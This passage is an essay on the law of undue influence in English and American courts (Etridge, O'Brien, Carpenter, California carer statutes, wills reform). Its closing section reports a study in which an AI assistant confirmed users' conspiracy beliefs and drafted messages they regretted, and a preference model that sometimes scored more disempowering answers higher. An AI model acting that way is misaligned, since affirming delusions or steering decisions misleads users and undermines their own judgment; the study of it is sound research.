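Lord Nicholls said in paragraph 24 that the greater the disadvantage to the vulnerable person, the more cogent the explanation must be to rebut the presumption. If an elderly man gives his carer £2,000, she may need to show little more than that he wanted to thank her. That wish would do much less to explain a gift of his house. Lord Scott made a similar point about the relationship in paragraph 153. The presumption in Allcard was so strong that even independent legal advice might not have rebutted it, while in other cases a recipient may succeed without proving that the grantor saw a lawyer.

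Disadvantage is evidence of undue influence but not part of the wrong itself. A claimant who can prove that someone bullied her into a sale may have it set aside even if the price was fair, as the House of Lords had already held in CIBC Mortgages v Pitt (1994). She may also win without the presumption if she has other evidence that the recipient abused her trust.

Lord Nicholls also tried to stop judges from finding undue influence too easily. In paragraph 32 he wrote that the phrase implies impropriety, so a court should not condemn a husband for being as optimistic about his business as a reasonable husband would be. This reasoning sounds like the exploitation theory. In *Nature Resorts Ltd v First Citizens Bank Ltd* (2022), the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for several Commonwealth countries, gave a description that sounds more like impaired consent: a relationship in which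 one party's influence stops the other from exercising a free and independent judgment. A Cambridge Law Journal note, *Undue reticence on undue influence*, criticises the decision for arguably raising almost as many questions about the presumptions as it answered.

### Solicitors, doctors and spouses

Some claimants do not have to prove that they trusted the recipient. Lord Nicholls gave examples in paragraph 18: children and their parents, wards and their guardians, beneficiaries of a trust and their trustees, clients and their solicitors, and patients and their doctors. In such relationships courts irrebuttably presume that the stronger party had influence, so a solicitor who buys a client's house cannot defend himself with evidence that she never listened to him.

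This presumption establishes only that the solicitor had influence over the client. Whether he misused it remains a question of evidence, and the client must still point to a transaction that calls for explanation. Lord Hobhouse gave examples in paragraph 104. If a client leaves her family solicitor a small legacy or pays him a reasonable fee, no court will infer that he abused his position. But if he buys her property and she has grounds to say that the price was too low, he has to show that it was fair and that she agreed freely, knowing the facts.

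Husband and wife are not on the list, although judges have long known that a husband may have every opportunity to influence his wife. Lord Nicholls took the reason from the Australian judge Sir Owen Dixon, who wrote in Yerkey v Jones (1939) that there is nothing strange in a wife giving her husband large financial benefits out of affection. In the listed relationships, such as doctor and patient, people do not normally expect substantial gifts from the weaker party, whereas spouses often put property into each other's names. A wife can still prove that she left financial decisions to her husband, and a court will take the opportunities for abuse into account. AI assistants are not on the list either, so a user would also have to prove that she relied on one.

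### Birthday presents, fees and guarantees

Counsel for several of the wives asked the judges to drop the requirement that the transaction call for explanation, so that proof of trust alone would shift the burden. Lord Nicholls refused in paragraph 24 because the consequences would be absurd. A father would have to justify every birthday present from his daughter, and a doctor would have to prove that his patient had freely agreed to pay a reasonable bill, even though nothing about such transactions suggests that anything is wrong.

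It was harder to describe the transactions that do suggest undue influence. In 1985 Lord Scarman had used the label "manifest disadvantage", and judges had since struggled to decide whether it applied when a wife guaranteed her husband's overdraft. On a narrow view, she takes on a serious liability and receives nothing. But if his business pays for the family's food and housing, she has good reasons to support it. Mrs Etridge had signed two charges at the same meeting, one for the bank and one for the trustees of a private trust who had also lent to her husband. The trial judge found no manifest disadvantage in the bank's charge, because £100,000 of the bank's money had helped to buy the house. He did find it in the trustees' charge, because only £200,000 of the £395,000 it secured had gone towards the purchase. Lord Scott thought it unreal to draw different inferences from the two.

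Lord Nicholls discarded the label and went back to Lindley's question about ordinary motives. He concluded in paragraph 30 that a wife's guarantee of her husband's business debts does not ordinarily call for explanation, whether she gives it enthusiastically or with great anxiety. He accepted that some guarantees will call for explanation and left judges to recognise them.

This approach depends heavily on what a judge considers ordinary. Lord Scott wrote in paragraph 159 that a wife who keeps backing her husband with her own assets, after bitter experience of his decisions, is showing the natural loyalty of a married couple. That is true of many such wives, but the same facts would fit a woman who has learned that it is easier to sign. If enough people are in her position, their signatures will look ordinary too. The test therefore works best against grants that are rare as well as harmful.

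### What a solicitor must explain

Advice often decides whether a recipient has rebutted the presumption, but Lord Nicholls warned in paragraph 20 against treating it as a formality that always works. A solicitor can normally make a person understand what she is about to do, but she may still be under the other party's influence. Suppose a solicitor tells a woman that she could lose her flat if she guarantees her brother's loan. She may be able to repeat the warning word for word and still sign because she has never refused her brother anything. Whether the advice had what Lord Nicholls called "an emancipating effect" is a question of fact in each case.

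Lord Hobhouse wrote in paragraph 111 that explanation was essential because banks' forms were so long and obscure that few private guarantors would read them. But he called it a fallacy to confuse understanding a transaction with being free from undue influence. He openly disagreed with Lord Scott, who thought that in ordinary cases a bank could rely on a wife's signature if it had good reason to believe she understood the transaction.

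The Court of Appeal had said that a solicitor must satisfy himself that the wife was free from improper influence. If he was not satisfied, he had to advise her against the transaction and refuse to continue if she insisted. Lord Nicholls thought this went much too far. He wrote in paragraph 53 that most wives would resent the questions such an inquiry would require, and that solicitors are not equipped to answer them reliably. The husband would end up paying for an expensive investigation when, in most cases, there was no improper influence to find.

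Lord Nicholls set out what the solicitor has to do in paragraphs 64 to 68. The solicitor must meet the wife face to face, without her husband, and use language she can follow. He should tell her that he is there because the bank will rely on his involvement to answer any later claim that her husband overbore her or that she did not understand. He must explain the documents and their practical consequences, including that she could lose her home and become bankrupt. He has to go through the amount of her liability, her husband's present debts, what other assets could repay them, and the bank's power to increase the loan without asking her. He must make clear that the choice is hers alone. He needs her permission before he confirms anything to the bank, and he should ask whether she would rather have him negotiate, for example to limit what she might owe.

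The solicitor does not have to approve of the transaction. If he thinks it is a bad one, he should say so and give his reasons, but his client is an adult and may take a foolish risk for her own reasons. He should decline to act further only where it is "glaringly obvious" that someone is grievously wronging her (paragraph 62).

The wife's solicitor may also act for the husband. Lord Nicholls accepted that a wife may speak less openly to such a solicitor, and that he may give her interests less weight, perhaps without noticing. He still thought that the extra cost of a separate solicitor outweighed the benefit, partly because some wives would rather talk to a family solicitor they know than to a stranger. The solicitor must refuse the work if he has a conflict of interest, and when he advises the wife he owes his duties to her alone. Letting the husband's solicitor advise the wife seems the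 least convincing part of the scheme. If the worry is that the husband has too much influence over her, an adviser whom he chose and pays is poorly placed to reduce it. Evidence in one of the appeals also weakens the argument about cost. Well before the House of Lords first laid down rules for these cases, National Westminster Bank had instructed its managers to make sure that the solicitor who witnessed the wife's signature was not also acting for the borrower.

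### When a bank has to act

In seven of the eight appeals, the wife's dispute was with the bank, which wanted the house, rather than with her husband. In most of the cases he was helping her to keep the house. A bank that lends money has given value, so it does not lose its security merely because someone else exerted the influence, whereas a relative who had received a gift would lose the gift. Traditionally the wife could have the security set aside only if the bank had known about her husband's conduct, which it almost never had.

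The House of Lords changed this in Barclays Bank v O'Brien (1994). As the UK Supreme Court recounts the facts, Mr O'Brien persuaded his wife to mortgage their home as security for his company's overdraft. He told her the mortgage was limited to £60,000 and would last three weeks, and she signed without reading it. The overdraft later passed £154,000, and the bank tried to enforce the mortgage in full. The judges let it recover only up to the £60,000 she believed she was risking. Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that some transactions should put a lender "on inquiry", meaning it must take reasonable steps to make sure the wife has agreed properly. If it does not, the court treats it as having known of any wrong the husband committed.

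Lord Nicholls conceded in Etridge that "on inquiry" is a misnomer, because a bank has no practical way to find out what a couple said to each other at home and isn't expected to try. Its task is to reduce the risk that the wife signs under a misapprehension or because of undue influence.

Because the task is modest, a common event can trigger it. Lord Nicholls held in paragraph 44 that a bank is on inquiry whenever a wife offers to stand surety for her husband's debts, meaning that she agrees to pay them if he does not. The bank need not consider how much she trusts him. The same applies to husbands who stand surety for wives and to unmarried couples, whether or not they live together. In paragraph 87 he extended the rule to every surety whose relationship with the debtor is non-commercial. He had in mind cases such as Credit Lyonnais v Burch (1997), in which a junior employee with no shares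 in the company gave an unlimited guarantee of its overdraft and a charge over her own flat. The rule does not cover a guarantor who charges a fee, or a company that guarantees another in its group, because they can look after themselves.

The threshold for requiring a bank to take precautions is far lower than the one for presuming undue influence. A court does not ordinarily infer from a wife's guarantee that her husband abused her trust, but the guarantee always obliges the bank to take precautions. A careless bank therefore does not automatically lose. The wife must first prove that her husband wronged her. Mrs Etridge failed to prove this, so the bank's conduct could not affect the outcome.

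In O'Brien, Lord Browne-Wilkinson had expected banks to protect themselves by meeting the wife in private. Banks had instead kept sending couples to solicitors, mainly for fear that the wife would later claim the manager had made promises at the meeting. The results were often poor. Mrs Wallace, another of the eight, said that she spent three or four minutes at most in the office of a solicitor instructed by the bank, and that he told her nothing about what she was signing. He wrote on the charge that she appeared "perfectly to understand it". In Mrs Harris's case, the bank asked her husband's solicitors to confirm that she had received independent advice, and took about nine months to notice that they had not done so. The judges sent both cases to trial.

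For future transactions, Lord Nicholls laid down a procedure in paragraph 79 that lawyers now call the Etridge protocol. The bank must write directly to the wife to tell her that, for its own protection, it will require a solicitor's written confirmation that he has explained the documents to her, and that once she has signed she should not be able to dispute that they bind her. She names the solicitor, and the bank waits for her reply before going ahead. It sends the solicitor the financial information he needs, including the husband's debts and the terms of the new loan. If the husband will not let the bank disclose these, the transaction cannot proceed. If the bank suspects that he has misled her or that she is not acting freely, it must tell her solicitor why. Finally, it obtains the written confirmation. In its later summary, the Supreme Court said that the bank requires the confirmation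 for "her own protection", which weakens the warning in Lord Nicholls's version.

A bank that follows these steps can normally enforce its charge even if the solicitor advised the wife badly, though she may sue the solicitor. The bank loses this protection if it knew, or should have realised from the facts it had, that she had not received proper advice. It also has no such protection if the solicitor was never acting for her, which Mrs Wallace said was true in her case.

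The protocol therefore checks mainly for understanding, which Lord Nicholls had said may not be enough to free a person's will. The two positions are consistent because the bank is treated differently from the husband. A husband who keeps a benefit from his wife has to answer the evidence that he abused her trust, and he may fail even if she understood the document. The bank took no part in the persuasion, so the judges asked it only to take reasonable precautions. Lord Bingham accepted in paragraph 3 that these would reduce but not remove the risk that a husband had coerced his wife. Some people who signed under undue influence will still lose their homes under this rule, which the judges thought was necessary to let families borrow against them.

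### A loan that was partly for one partner

Etridge kept a distinction between guarantees and joint loans. When a couple borrow together, the bank is on inquiry only if it knows that the money is really for one of them. In Pitt, decided with O'Brien, a husband pressed his wife to remortgage their home so that he could buy shares. The lender believed that they were buying a second home together. The wife proved undue influence against her husband, but the lender kept its security because nothing it knew distinguished the loan from an ordinary joint loan.

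Catherine Waller-Edwards's £384,000 remortgage was partly joint borrowing with her partner, Nicholas Bishop, and partly borrowing to pay his debts. She had previously had savings of £150,000 and a home worth about £600,000, which she gave up for a property Bishop was building. The lender, One Savings Bank, understood that about £233,000 of the loan would pay off an existing mortgage and £100,000 would go towards another home for the couple. It also required Bishop to pay off his £25,000 car loan and £14,500 credit card debt, which together made up just over a tenth of the loan. The bank did not know that he would use £142,000 to pay his former wife in their divorce.

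According to *Tempering the wind to the shorn lamb*, an article in the Financial Remedies Journal, the trial judge relied on the presumption to find undue influence, and the bank could not rebut it. Bishop took no part in the trial. The judge still gave the bank possession because he saw the transaction as essentially a joint loan. Two appeal courts agreed. The Court of Appeal said that judges should look at such a loan as a whole and decide, as a matter of fact and degree, whether it was for one partner's purposes. The court also asked how a bank could know which partner had really benefited from a car or a credit card.

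In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Lady Simler held that a lender is on inquiry in any non-commercial loan if, on its face, a more than trivial part of it will pay off one borrower's debts, so that the loan might not be to the other's financial advantage. The lender must then follow the Etridge protocol, as it would for a guarantee. The £39,500 was clearly more than trivial. It made no difference who had driven the car, because Waller-Edwards had taken on legal liability for a debt that was not hers and received nothing in return.

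The barristers' chambers 3VB (2025) point out that the much larger divorce payment did not help her because the court looks at the transaction as it appeared to the lender. The bank's underwriter had testified that the bank would have insisted on independent legal advice if it had known about the £142,000. A borrower's protection can thus depend on a small debt that her partner disclosed and not on a larger one that he concealed.

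Lady Simler gave two main reasons for a fixed rule. The protocol has no lighter version for less worrying loans, so she saw no room for a sliding scale in deciding when it applies. Banks also process large numbers of applications, and their staff can follow a rule much more easily than weigh the purposes of each loan. She added that the guarantee element carries the same risk with or without a joint loan. That argument is weaker, because a woman who is also getting a new home from the loan has an ordinary reason to sign that a pure guarantor lacks, so her signature seems less suspicious. The two practical reasons are enough to support the rule.

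The bank's counsel warned of extra cost and delay for borrowers but produced no evidence of either. Lady Simler cited a report published by the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British lenders, suggesting that as many as one in six women in the UK have experienced financial abuse by a partner or former partner. The court left the parties either to agree on what should happen to the mortgage or to return to the county court.

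Lawyers have responded to the decision in different ways. Rowan (2025), in *Economic abuse, the bank, and the devil in the detail*, had criticised the Court of Appeal for missing a chance to reassess what banks should do for victims of economic abuse. Wilberforce Chambers' *Case Analysis* summarises Daniel Jukes's argument that the Supreme Court went wrong and that the certainty it promised is an illusion. Wicks, who had been the bank's counsel, and Kilcoyne (2026) write in *Real property, real impact* that the rule catches many loans with no sign of abuse, but also requires so little of lenders that it may discourage them from looking into what their customers need.

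Wicks and Kilcoyne also report two later cases. In Jewkes v Watson, the High Court in England set aside a deed that had transferred a father's debts to his children. In Excel-A-Rate v Blaney, the Court of Appeal in Northern Ireland held that a lender can discharge its responsibility by following the protocol, but that other steps may also be enough, depending on the facts. Wicks and Kilcoyne expect most lenders to keep to the protocol anyway, because a bank that devises its own precautions won't know whether they are adequate until a borrower challenges them in court.

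## Beneficiaries who help arrange the grant: American tests

English judges ask whether a grant calls for explanation. American courts also look closely at procurement, the recipient's active part in arranging the grant. Most of the American disputes concern wills, so the person who could best say what happened has died.

A much-cited example is the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re Estate of Carpenter* (1971). Coketine Carpenter was a 52-year-old widow with four grown children. In August 1966, when she was gravely ill with cirrhosis of the liver, her daughter Mary arranged for a hospital in Daytona Beach, where Mary lived, to admit her. Two days later Mary called her own lawyer, Russell Troutman, and told him that her mother wanted a will leaving everything to Mary and naming her as executor. Mary called again the next day to stress that the will was urgent.

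Troutman drew up the will and drove to the hospital. He questioned Mrs Carpenter without Mary in the room, mainly to make sure she knew that the will left out her three sons. Then he brought in two witnesses, one of them a doctor, read the will to her and questioned her again. She signed it and died four days later. Two of the sons, Ben and Bill, challenged the will.

The trial judge found that Mrs Carpenter had been fondest of Ben and had often said she meant to divide her estate equally. She had been drinking up to a fifth of a gallon of whiskey a day, and in her last days she was also taking barbiturates. When she signed, she said her sons did not love her, but the judge found no evidence that this was true. He held the will void.

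### Seven signs of procurement

Florida courts presume undue influence when a person who benefits substantially from a will had a confidential relationship with its maker and was active in procuring it. The judges defined a confidential relationship broadly, as any in which one person trusts and relies on another, whether or not it is a formal legal relationship. Mary plainly benefited, and she had testified that her mother depended on her heavily.

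To decide whether she had procured the will, the court collected seven signs from earlier Florida cases:

- The beneficiary was there when the maker signed the will.
- The beneficiary was there when the maker said she wanted a will.
- The beneficiary recommended the lawyer.
- The beneficiary knew what the will contained before the maker signed it.
- The beneficiary gave the lawyer his instructions.
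- The beneficiary found the witnesses.
- The beneficiary kept the will afterwards.

The judges said that other signs might also matter and that a challenger need not prove all seven. They found at least four in Mary's case. She had heard her mother's wish, chosen the lawyer, told him what to write, and been present for part of his questioning. But Troutman had arranged for the witnesses and kept the will.

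None of these acts is improper in itself. Mrs Carpenter had no telephone in her room, and a kind daughter might have done everything Mary did. A lower court had thought Mary was mainly her mother's messenger. The signs are useful for judging how far the beneficiary controlled the making of the grant, but they do not show what its maker wanted. Some of them could also apply to an AI assistant that drafts the permission it recommends.

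Earlier Florida decisions had required a beneficiary in Mary's position to disprove undue influence. The Supreme Court of Florida rejected that rule because undue influence is often as hard to disprove as to prove, so the beneficiary would nearly always lose. Instead, she only had to give a reasonable explanation of her part in the matter. The presumption then no longer applied, but the facts behind it remained evidence from which a judge could infer undue influence. This is close to the evidential presumption that Lord Nicholls later described in Etridge.

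Mary had given such an explanation, so the case went back to the trial court. Neither side offered new evidence. The court accepted that she had dispelled the presumption, but it weighed the same facts again and still found undue influence. She appealed, and the Florida District Court of Appeal ruled against her in *In Re Estate of Carpenter* (1974). The appeal judges would have held the evidence insufficient if the Supreme Court had not already ruled that it could support the finding.

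In 2002 the Florida legislature shifted the burden of proof to the beneficiary when the presumption arises, declaring that the presumption carries out a public policy against the abuse of confidential relationships. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the beneficiary now loses, whereas under Carpenter the challenger would have lost. *Florida's New Statutory Presumption of Undue Influence*, an article in the Florida Bar Journal, explains that Carpenter still governs how the presumption arises, so the seven signs still matter. The article supports the change because an accused beneficiary typically testifies that he did nothing wrong and the dead person cannot contradict him.

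### The Restatement's suspicious circumstances

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, practising lawyers and scholars, publishes Restatements that summarise American case law. Courts often follow them but do not have to. The Restatement (Third) of Property (2003) lists procurement as one of several suspicious circumstances that can raise a presumption of undue influence when there is also a confidential relationship.

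The Restatement divides confidential relationships into three kinds: fiduciary, reliant and dominant-subservient. A lawyer and client, for example, have a fiduciary relationship. In a reliant relationship, the donor is guided by someone's advice or trusts that person to act in her interest, as a customer may trust a financial adviser. A dominant-subservient relationship may exist between a hired carer and a feeble patient, or between an adult child and an ailing parent.

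The difference affects how much a challenger has to prove. The law professors David Horton and Reid Weisbord discuss this in *The New Undue Influence*, a podcast from the American College of Trust and Estate Counsel. If the recipient was the donor's fiduciary, the challenger often needs to prove only the suspicious circumstances. Otherwise she must reconstruct how the donor and recipient dealt with each other over many years, usually after one of them has died.

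To decide whether the circumstances are suspicious, a court considers the donor's physical or mental weakness and the recipient's part in preparing the will. It also considers whether the donor had independent advice, whether anyone acted in secrecy or haste, and whether the recipient had changed the donor's attitude to other people. It compares the new will with earlier ones to see whether the donor had departed from a settled plan. It also asks whether a reasonable person would regard the gift as unnatural, unjust or unfair. This last question is the most open to abuse, because a gift that seems unnatural to a judge may have seemed obvious to the donor.

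### Excessive persuasion in California

For many years the California Probate Code used the term "undue influence" without defining it. This gap prompted the San Francisco Superior Court to begin a study, published in 2010 as *Undue Influence*. The legislature then adopted a definition, which has applied to wills and gifts since January 2014. Under section 86 of the code, this definition supplements the meaning that judges had developed without replacing it.

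FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code* defines undue influence as "excessive persuasion" that overcomes a person's free will, causes her to act or refrain from acting, and produces an inequitable result. A court must consider how vulnerable the victim was and whether the influencer knew or should have known it. It must also consider his tactics, the fairness of the result, and his apparent authority, which may come from being a relative, a carer or an expert. An unfair result alone does not prove undue influence.

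The tactics include controlling someone's medication, sleep or contact with others, and starting changes to her property rights in haste or secrecy. They also include the "use of affection", which is difficult to apply because affection is also the most common honest reason for a gift. The definition is narrower than English law in one respect, because it requires an inequitable result.

### Carers, drafters and the independent lawyer

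California has stricter rules for people whose work gives them an unusual opportunity to benefit. The legislature passed them in 1993 in response to reports about a lawyer who had drafted numerous wills and trusts for elderly people and made himself a major or the only beneficiary. It extended the rules to carers in 1997 because they often work alone with the people who depend on them.

Under section 21380 of the California Probate Code, a court presumes fraud or undue influence when a will or similar document benefits the person who drafted it. The same presumption applies to a gift to the carer of a "dependent adult", if the adult signed while the carer was working for them or within 90 days before or after. The section also covers close relatives, cohabitants and employees of the drafter or carer, so a carer cannot avoid it by having a house left to his sister. A drafter cannot rebut the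 presumption, and a carer can do so only with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than Florida's. A carer who fails must pay the costs of the case.

A dependent adult aged 65 or over is someone who cannot properly provide for her own physical needs, or who has difficulty managing her money or resisting undue influence because of certain mental deficits. The test for younger adults is similar but slightly stricter. In *Terminology Relating to Persons with Disabilities* (2026), the staff of the California Law Revision Commission, which advises the legislature, propose to replace the term "dependent adult" because it can demean people who live independently, but they would keep the definition unchanged.

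Friends who become carers have been the most difficult case. In Bernard v. Foley (2006), the Supreme Court of California held that the presumption then in force applied even to friends who had helped without pay. The Chief Justice agreed with that reading but asked the legislature to reconsider the statute. He thought that a friend who gives years of unpaid care is less likely to be motivated by money, and that relatives have more time to notice if something is wrong. In 2008, the California Law Revision Commission proposed limiting the presumption to people who provide care as a paid occupation.

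The legislature chose a narrower exception. Section 21362 of the California Probate Code exempts an unpaid helper who had a personal relationship with the adult at least 90 days before the help began and at least six months before the adult's death. If the adult entered hospice care, the relationship must also have begun before then.

*Robinson v. Gutierrez* (2023), a California Court of Appeal case, concerned whether a carer who received free room and board was "unpaid". Elvira Gutierrez moved in with Gwyneth Robinson in 2015 and cleaned, did the laundry and drove her around in return for her room and board. In October 2018 Robinson instructed a lawyer from her hospital bed to leave everything to Gutierrez. Robinson signed the documents at home and died ten days later. The trial judge found too little evidence of undue influence and held that Gutierrez was exempt from the presumption of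 it, because room and board was not taxable income. The appeal judges reversed the decision and applied the presumption to Gutierrez because room and board was a form of payment. A housemate who gave the same care but paid her own rent might have been exempt, although it is hard to see why paying rent would weaken her influence.

Under section 21384 of the California Probate Code, a carer can avoid the presumption if a lawyer signs a certificate of independent review. The lawyer must advise the donor without any heir or proposed beneficiary present, and must explain the consequences of the gift, including its effect on her heirs and on anyone who would have benefited under an earlier will. He must also try to find out whether the gift results from fraud or undue influence, and the certificate records his conclusion that it does not.

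Section 21370 of the California Probate Code requires the lawyer who certifies a gift to have no legal, business, financial, professional or personal relationship with the beneficiary. Troutman would have failed this test because Mary Carpenter was his client. The lawyer who drafted the will may certify a gift in it only if the gift is to a carer. Daily Journal's *The Caregiver Statute* welcomes this exception and notes that small gifts and gifts to certain blood relatives need no certificate.

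California thus asks a lawyer to make the kind of inquiry that Lord Nicholls thought went too far in Etridge. This is more reasonable in California, because the procedure applies to a much smaller class of gifts that already look risky. But one private conversation may reveal little about a donor who has relied on the same carer for years.

### Wills in England

English courts apply no presumption of undue influence to wills, as the law firm Ashfords notes in its comments on proposals for reform. The challenger must prove coercion, meaning pressure that overpowered the will-maker's mind without convincing her. The rule for lifetime gifts is very different. If Dennis Pritler had left his savings to his neighbour in his will, his cousin would have had to prove that the neighbour coerced him.

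There is some reason to treat wills differently. The maker gives up nothing while she lives and can revoke the will whenever she likes. But the heirs bear the loss after her death, when she, the best witness, can no longer testify.

The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms to the government, concluded that undue influence is too hard to prove. Its report *Modernising Wills Law* (May 2025) recommended that a court should be able to infer undue influence when the evidence gives reasonable grounds to suspect it. The court would have to consider any relationship of influence, the suspected person's conduct in relation to the will, and the circumstances in which the will's maker signed it. The conduct factor resembles Florida's test of procurement, but the Commission proposed no fixed list of signs.

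If the court inferred undue influence, anyone seeking to uphold the will would have to satisfy the court, on the balance of probabilities, that none had occurred and that the will reflected the maker's own freely formed intentions. The Law Commission calls this an evidential burden. It seems heavier than the burden in Carpenter, which a beneficiary could meet with a reasonable explanation, and closer to the one Florida introduced in 2002.

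The proposal would also separate undue influence from the requirement that the person making the will knew and approved its contents. The Law Commission was concerned that people had been relying on that requirement when their real complaint was undue influence. The Commission attached a draft bill and left the government to decide whether to change the law.

### Sincere but unconventional wishes

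Making wills easier to challenge also makes it easier to defeat their makers' wishes. Leslie (1996) argues in *The Myth of Testamentary Freedom* that courts covertly enforce a moral duty to family. When a will offends a court, it uses doctrines such as undue influence to pass the estate to relatives, while claiming only to seek the maker's true intention.

Spivack (2010), in *Why the Testamentary Doctrine of Undue Influence Should Be Abolished*, tests the argument for abolition on an unattractive case. Roger Jacobs befriended Rose Lakatosh, an elderly woman in Pennsylvania who was estranged from most of her family. He visited her daily and ran errands for her. Within months he suggested that she give him a power of attorney (authority to act for her in legal and financial matters), and she agreed. She also made a will, drafted by his second cousin, that left him all but $1,000 of her $268,000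 estate. Jacobs used the power of attorney to transfer more than $128,000 to himself and a girlfriend, while Lakatosh lived in squalor with unpaid bills. After her death, a court rejected the will.

Spivack thinks the doctrine should be abolished even if that would have meant upholding Lakatosh's will. She questions whether the relatives who had abandoned Lakatosh deserved the money more than a man Lakatosh had called an "angel of mercy". She adds that the court could have rejected the will on other grounds, since Lakatosh had a weakened intellect and apparent delusions.

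Spivack's deeper objection is that the search for a wholly free will is futile. Someone who hands his watch to a mugger has, in a sense, chosen to, because he prefers losing it to dying. People who depend on each other also form their wishes together, and jurors tend to accept this in relationships like their own but not in others. The Restatement tries to reduce this danger by not applying the presumption of undue influence to gifts to unmarried partners and voluntary carers, but she considers this inadequate.

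The Lakatosh case is weak support for abolishing the doctrine. Jacobs's companionship might explain a generous legacy, but he was also taking her money while she could not pay her sewer bills. The charge that courts are biased towards families is harder to answer, because it depends on what happens across many cases.

Horton and Weisbord examined 6,817 probate and trust matters from California and found 175 trial-level cases of alleged undue influence. One hundred involved what they call the "new undue influence", meaning special presumptions against carers and drafters, civil claims for elder abuse, or demands for double damages and legal fees where someone had acted in bad faith. California courts must approve most settlements of estate disputes, so the files often contained terms that would be private elsewhere. The researchers could obtain the terms in 57 of the 121 cases that settled.

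The success rate is the amount a challenger received divided by what she would have won at trial. In a review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Tom Simmons reports that challengers from the donor's family did no better than other challengers. He also describes four cases in which challengers accused the donor's spouse of undue influence and called the marriage a sham, so being family did not protect a recipient from suspicion.

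These findings count against the claim that courts still routinely favour relatives, but they do not refute it. The files came from San Francisco and neighbouring Alameda County, where judges and jurors may be unusually accepting of unmarried partners. With so few known settlements, a modest bias could go undetected. Court files also would not show how many people avoided an unusual gift for fear that relatives would challenge it. The rules themselves can favour families too. California, for example, exempts certain relatives who act as carers from the presumption that paid carers face.

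Challengers who relied on the newer statutes obtained 51.9% of what they could have won, against 31.5% for those who used only the traditional doctrine, a statistically significant difference. Stronger cases may explain part of this difference, since lawyers may demand double damages mainly when their evidence is strong.

No challenger recovered any of the new remedies. Only nine cases reached a verdict, and the alleged wrongdoer won all eight that a judge decided without a jury. Jotwell reports that a challenger won one of the nine. The statutes therefore seem to work mostly through the threat of a larger loss. That threat can deter exploitation, but it can also persuade an innocent carer to give up part of a sincere gift. Horton and Weisbord also found that challengers often file both a probate petition and a civil complaint about the same events, which can lead to duplicate proceedings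 and inconsistent rulings.

When the legislature was considering double damages in 2013, a section of the State Bar warned that they would make such cases harder to settle. About 69% of the cases in the study settled, but without comparable figures from before the law changed, it is hard to tell whether the warning was wrong. Horton and Weisbord see little sign that the statutes have encouraged frivolous claims. Horton, Weisbord and Ryan (2026), in *Trust Litigation*, offer some support from 640 contested petitions about trusts in San Francisco. People bringing groundless suits might be expected to settle quickly or for very small sums, and few of these petitioners did. But roughly three-quarters of the disputes arose from how someone had managed a trust, so they are weaker evidence about undue influence.

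None of this resolves Spivack's complaint that the doctrine did nothing for Rose Lakatosh while she was alive. Jacobs took the money under a power of attorney. By the time she revoked it, he had been in her life for two years and had transferred almost half as much as the will would have given him.

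## Studies of AI influence over users' opinions and decisions

Courts usually examine one relationship at a time, often years after the grant, and hear from witnesses who have a stake in the result. Researchers who study AI can analyze companies' records of millions of conversations and run experiments that randomly assign which argument each person hears. Three large studies from 2026 used these methods to measure how much people defer to chatbots and how far chatbots can change their minds.

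### How often users hand over their judgment

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. The four researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, wanted to know how often an assistant leaves people with false beliefs, with value judgments that are not really their own, or with actions that conflict with what they care about. They call this situational disempowerment. A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

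A small Claude model screened out conversations with negligible relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, a conversation has mild potential for distorted action if the user asks whether to send a message now but still makes the decision themselves.

| Kind of potential | Example of a severe case | Conversations rated severe | Conversations with signs of actual disempowerment |
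|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The assistant confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgments | The user trusts only the assistant's ethical guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None detected |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

Severe cases were therefore rare, although 0.076% of 100 million conversations a day would still be 76,000. The three types of distortion rank differently by frequency when moderate cases are included. To look for patterns, the researchers grouped 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted actions, 7,883 for distorted value judgments and 7,200 for distorted beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one type of distortion,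 compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

The word "potential" matters because deferring to someone can be sensible. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicine and much of what the patient knows about their health. The doctor could misuse that position, but a patient loses nothing by following good advice. English courts likewise presume that a doctor has influence over a patient, but not that the doctor abused it.

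The researchers looked for signs of actual disempowerment within the same conversation. Some users sent a message that Claude had drafted, then wrote that they regretted it instantly or that "it wasn't me". Others acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed, and most of them still believed the theories. The figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message has little reason to go back and tell Claude. They also do not prove that Claude caused the harm, since people regret messages they wrote themselves and the study had no comparison group of people who made similar decisions without an assistant.

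The ratings are also approximate. On a test set, more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one step of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-step scale, because a rating of "moderate" is within one step of both "mild" and "severe".

The conversations that most resemble the relationships in the undue influence cases are those in which users treated Claude as an authority. The researchers grouped 539 conversations that the classifier had put in this category. In the largest group, users treated Claude as an expert or mentor. The classifier had mislabeled the second largest group, in which users claimed authority over Claude. Other users called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for routine decisions. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment, signs of actual disempowerment were more common when the user treated Claude as an authority or was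 emotionally attached to it. But the model rated each conversation separately, so the study could not track how one person's trust in Claude changed over time. A court would want that history before deciding that someone had gained ascendancy over a claimant.

Users also seemed to like these conversations. In a separate set that users chose to rate between late 2024 and late 2025, conversations with moderate or severe potential of each of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. People who rate conversations may not be typical, and a rating given on the day cannot reflect later regret. Even so, the result suggests that a user's satisfaction, like Miss Allcard's enthusiasm when she gave her inheritance to the sisterhood, is poor evidence of a free decision.

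The ratings also matter for developers, because many train their models partly on what users prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training. Anthropic had built it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes gave a higher score to the answer with more potential for disempowerment.

### Contests with debate champions and canvassers

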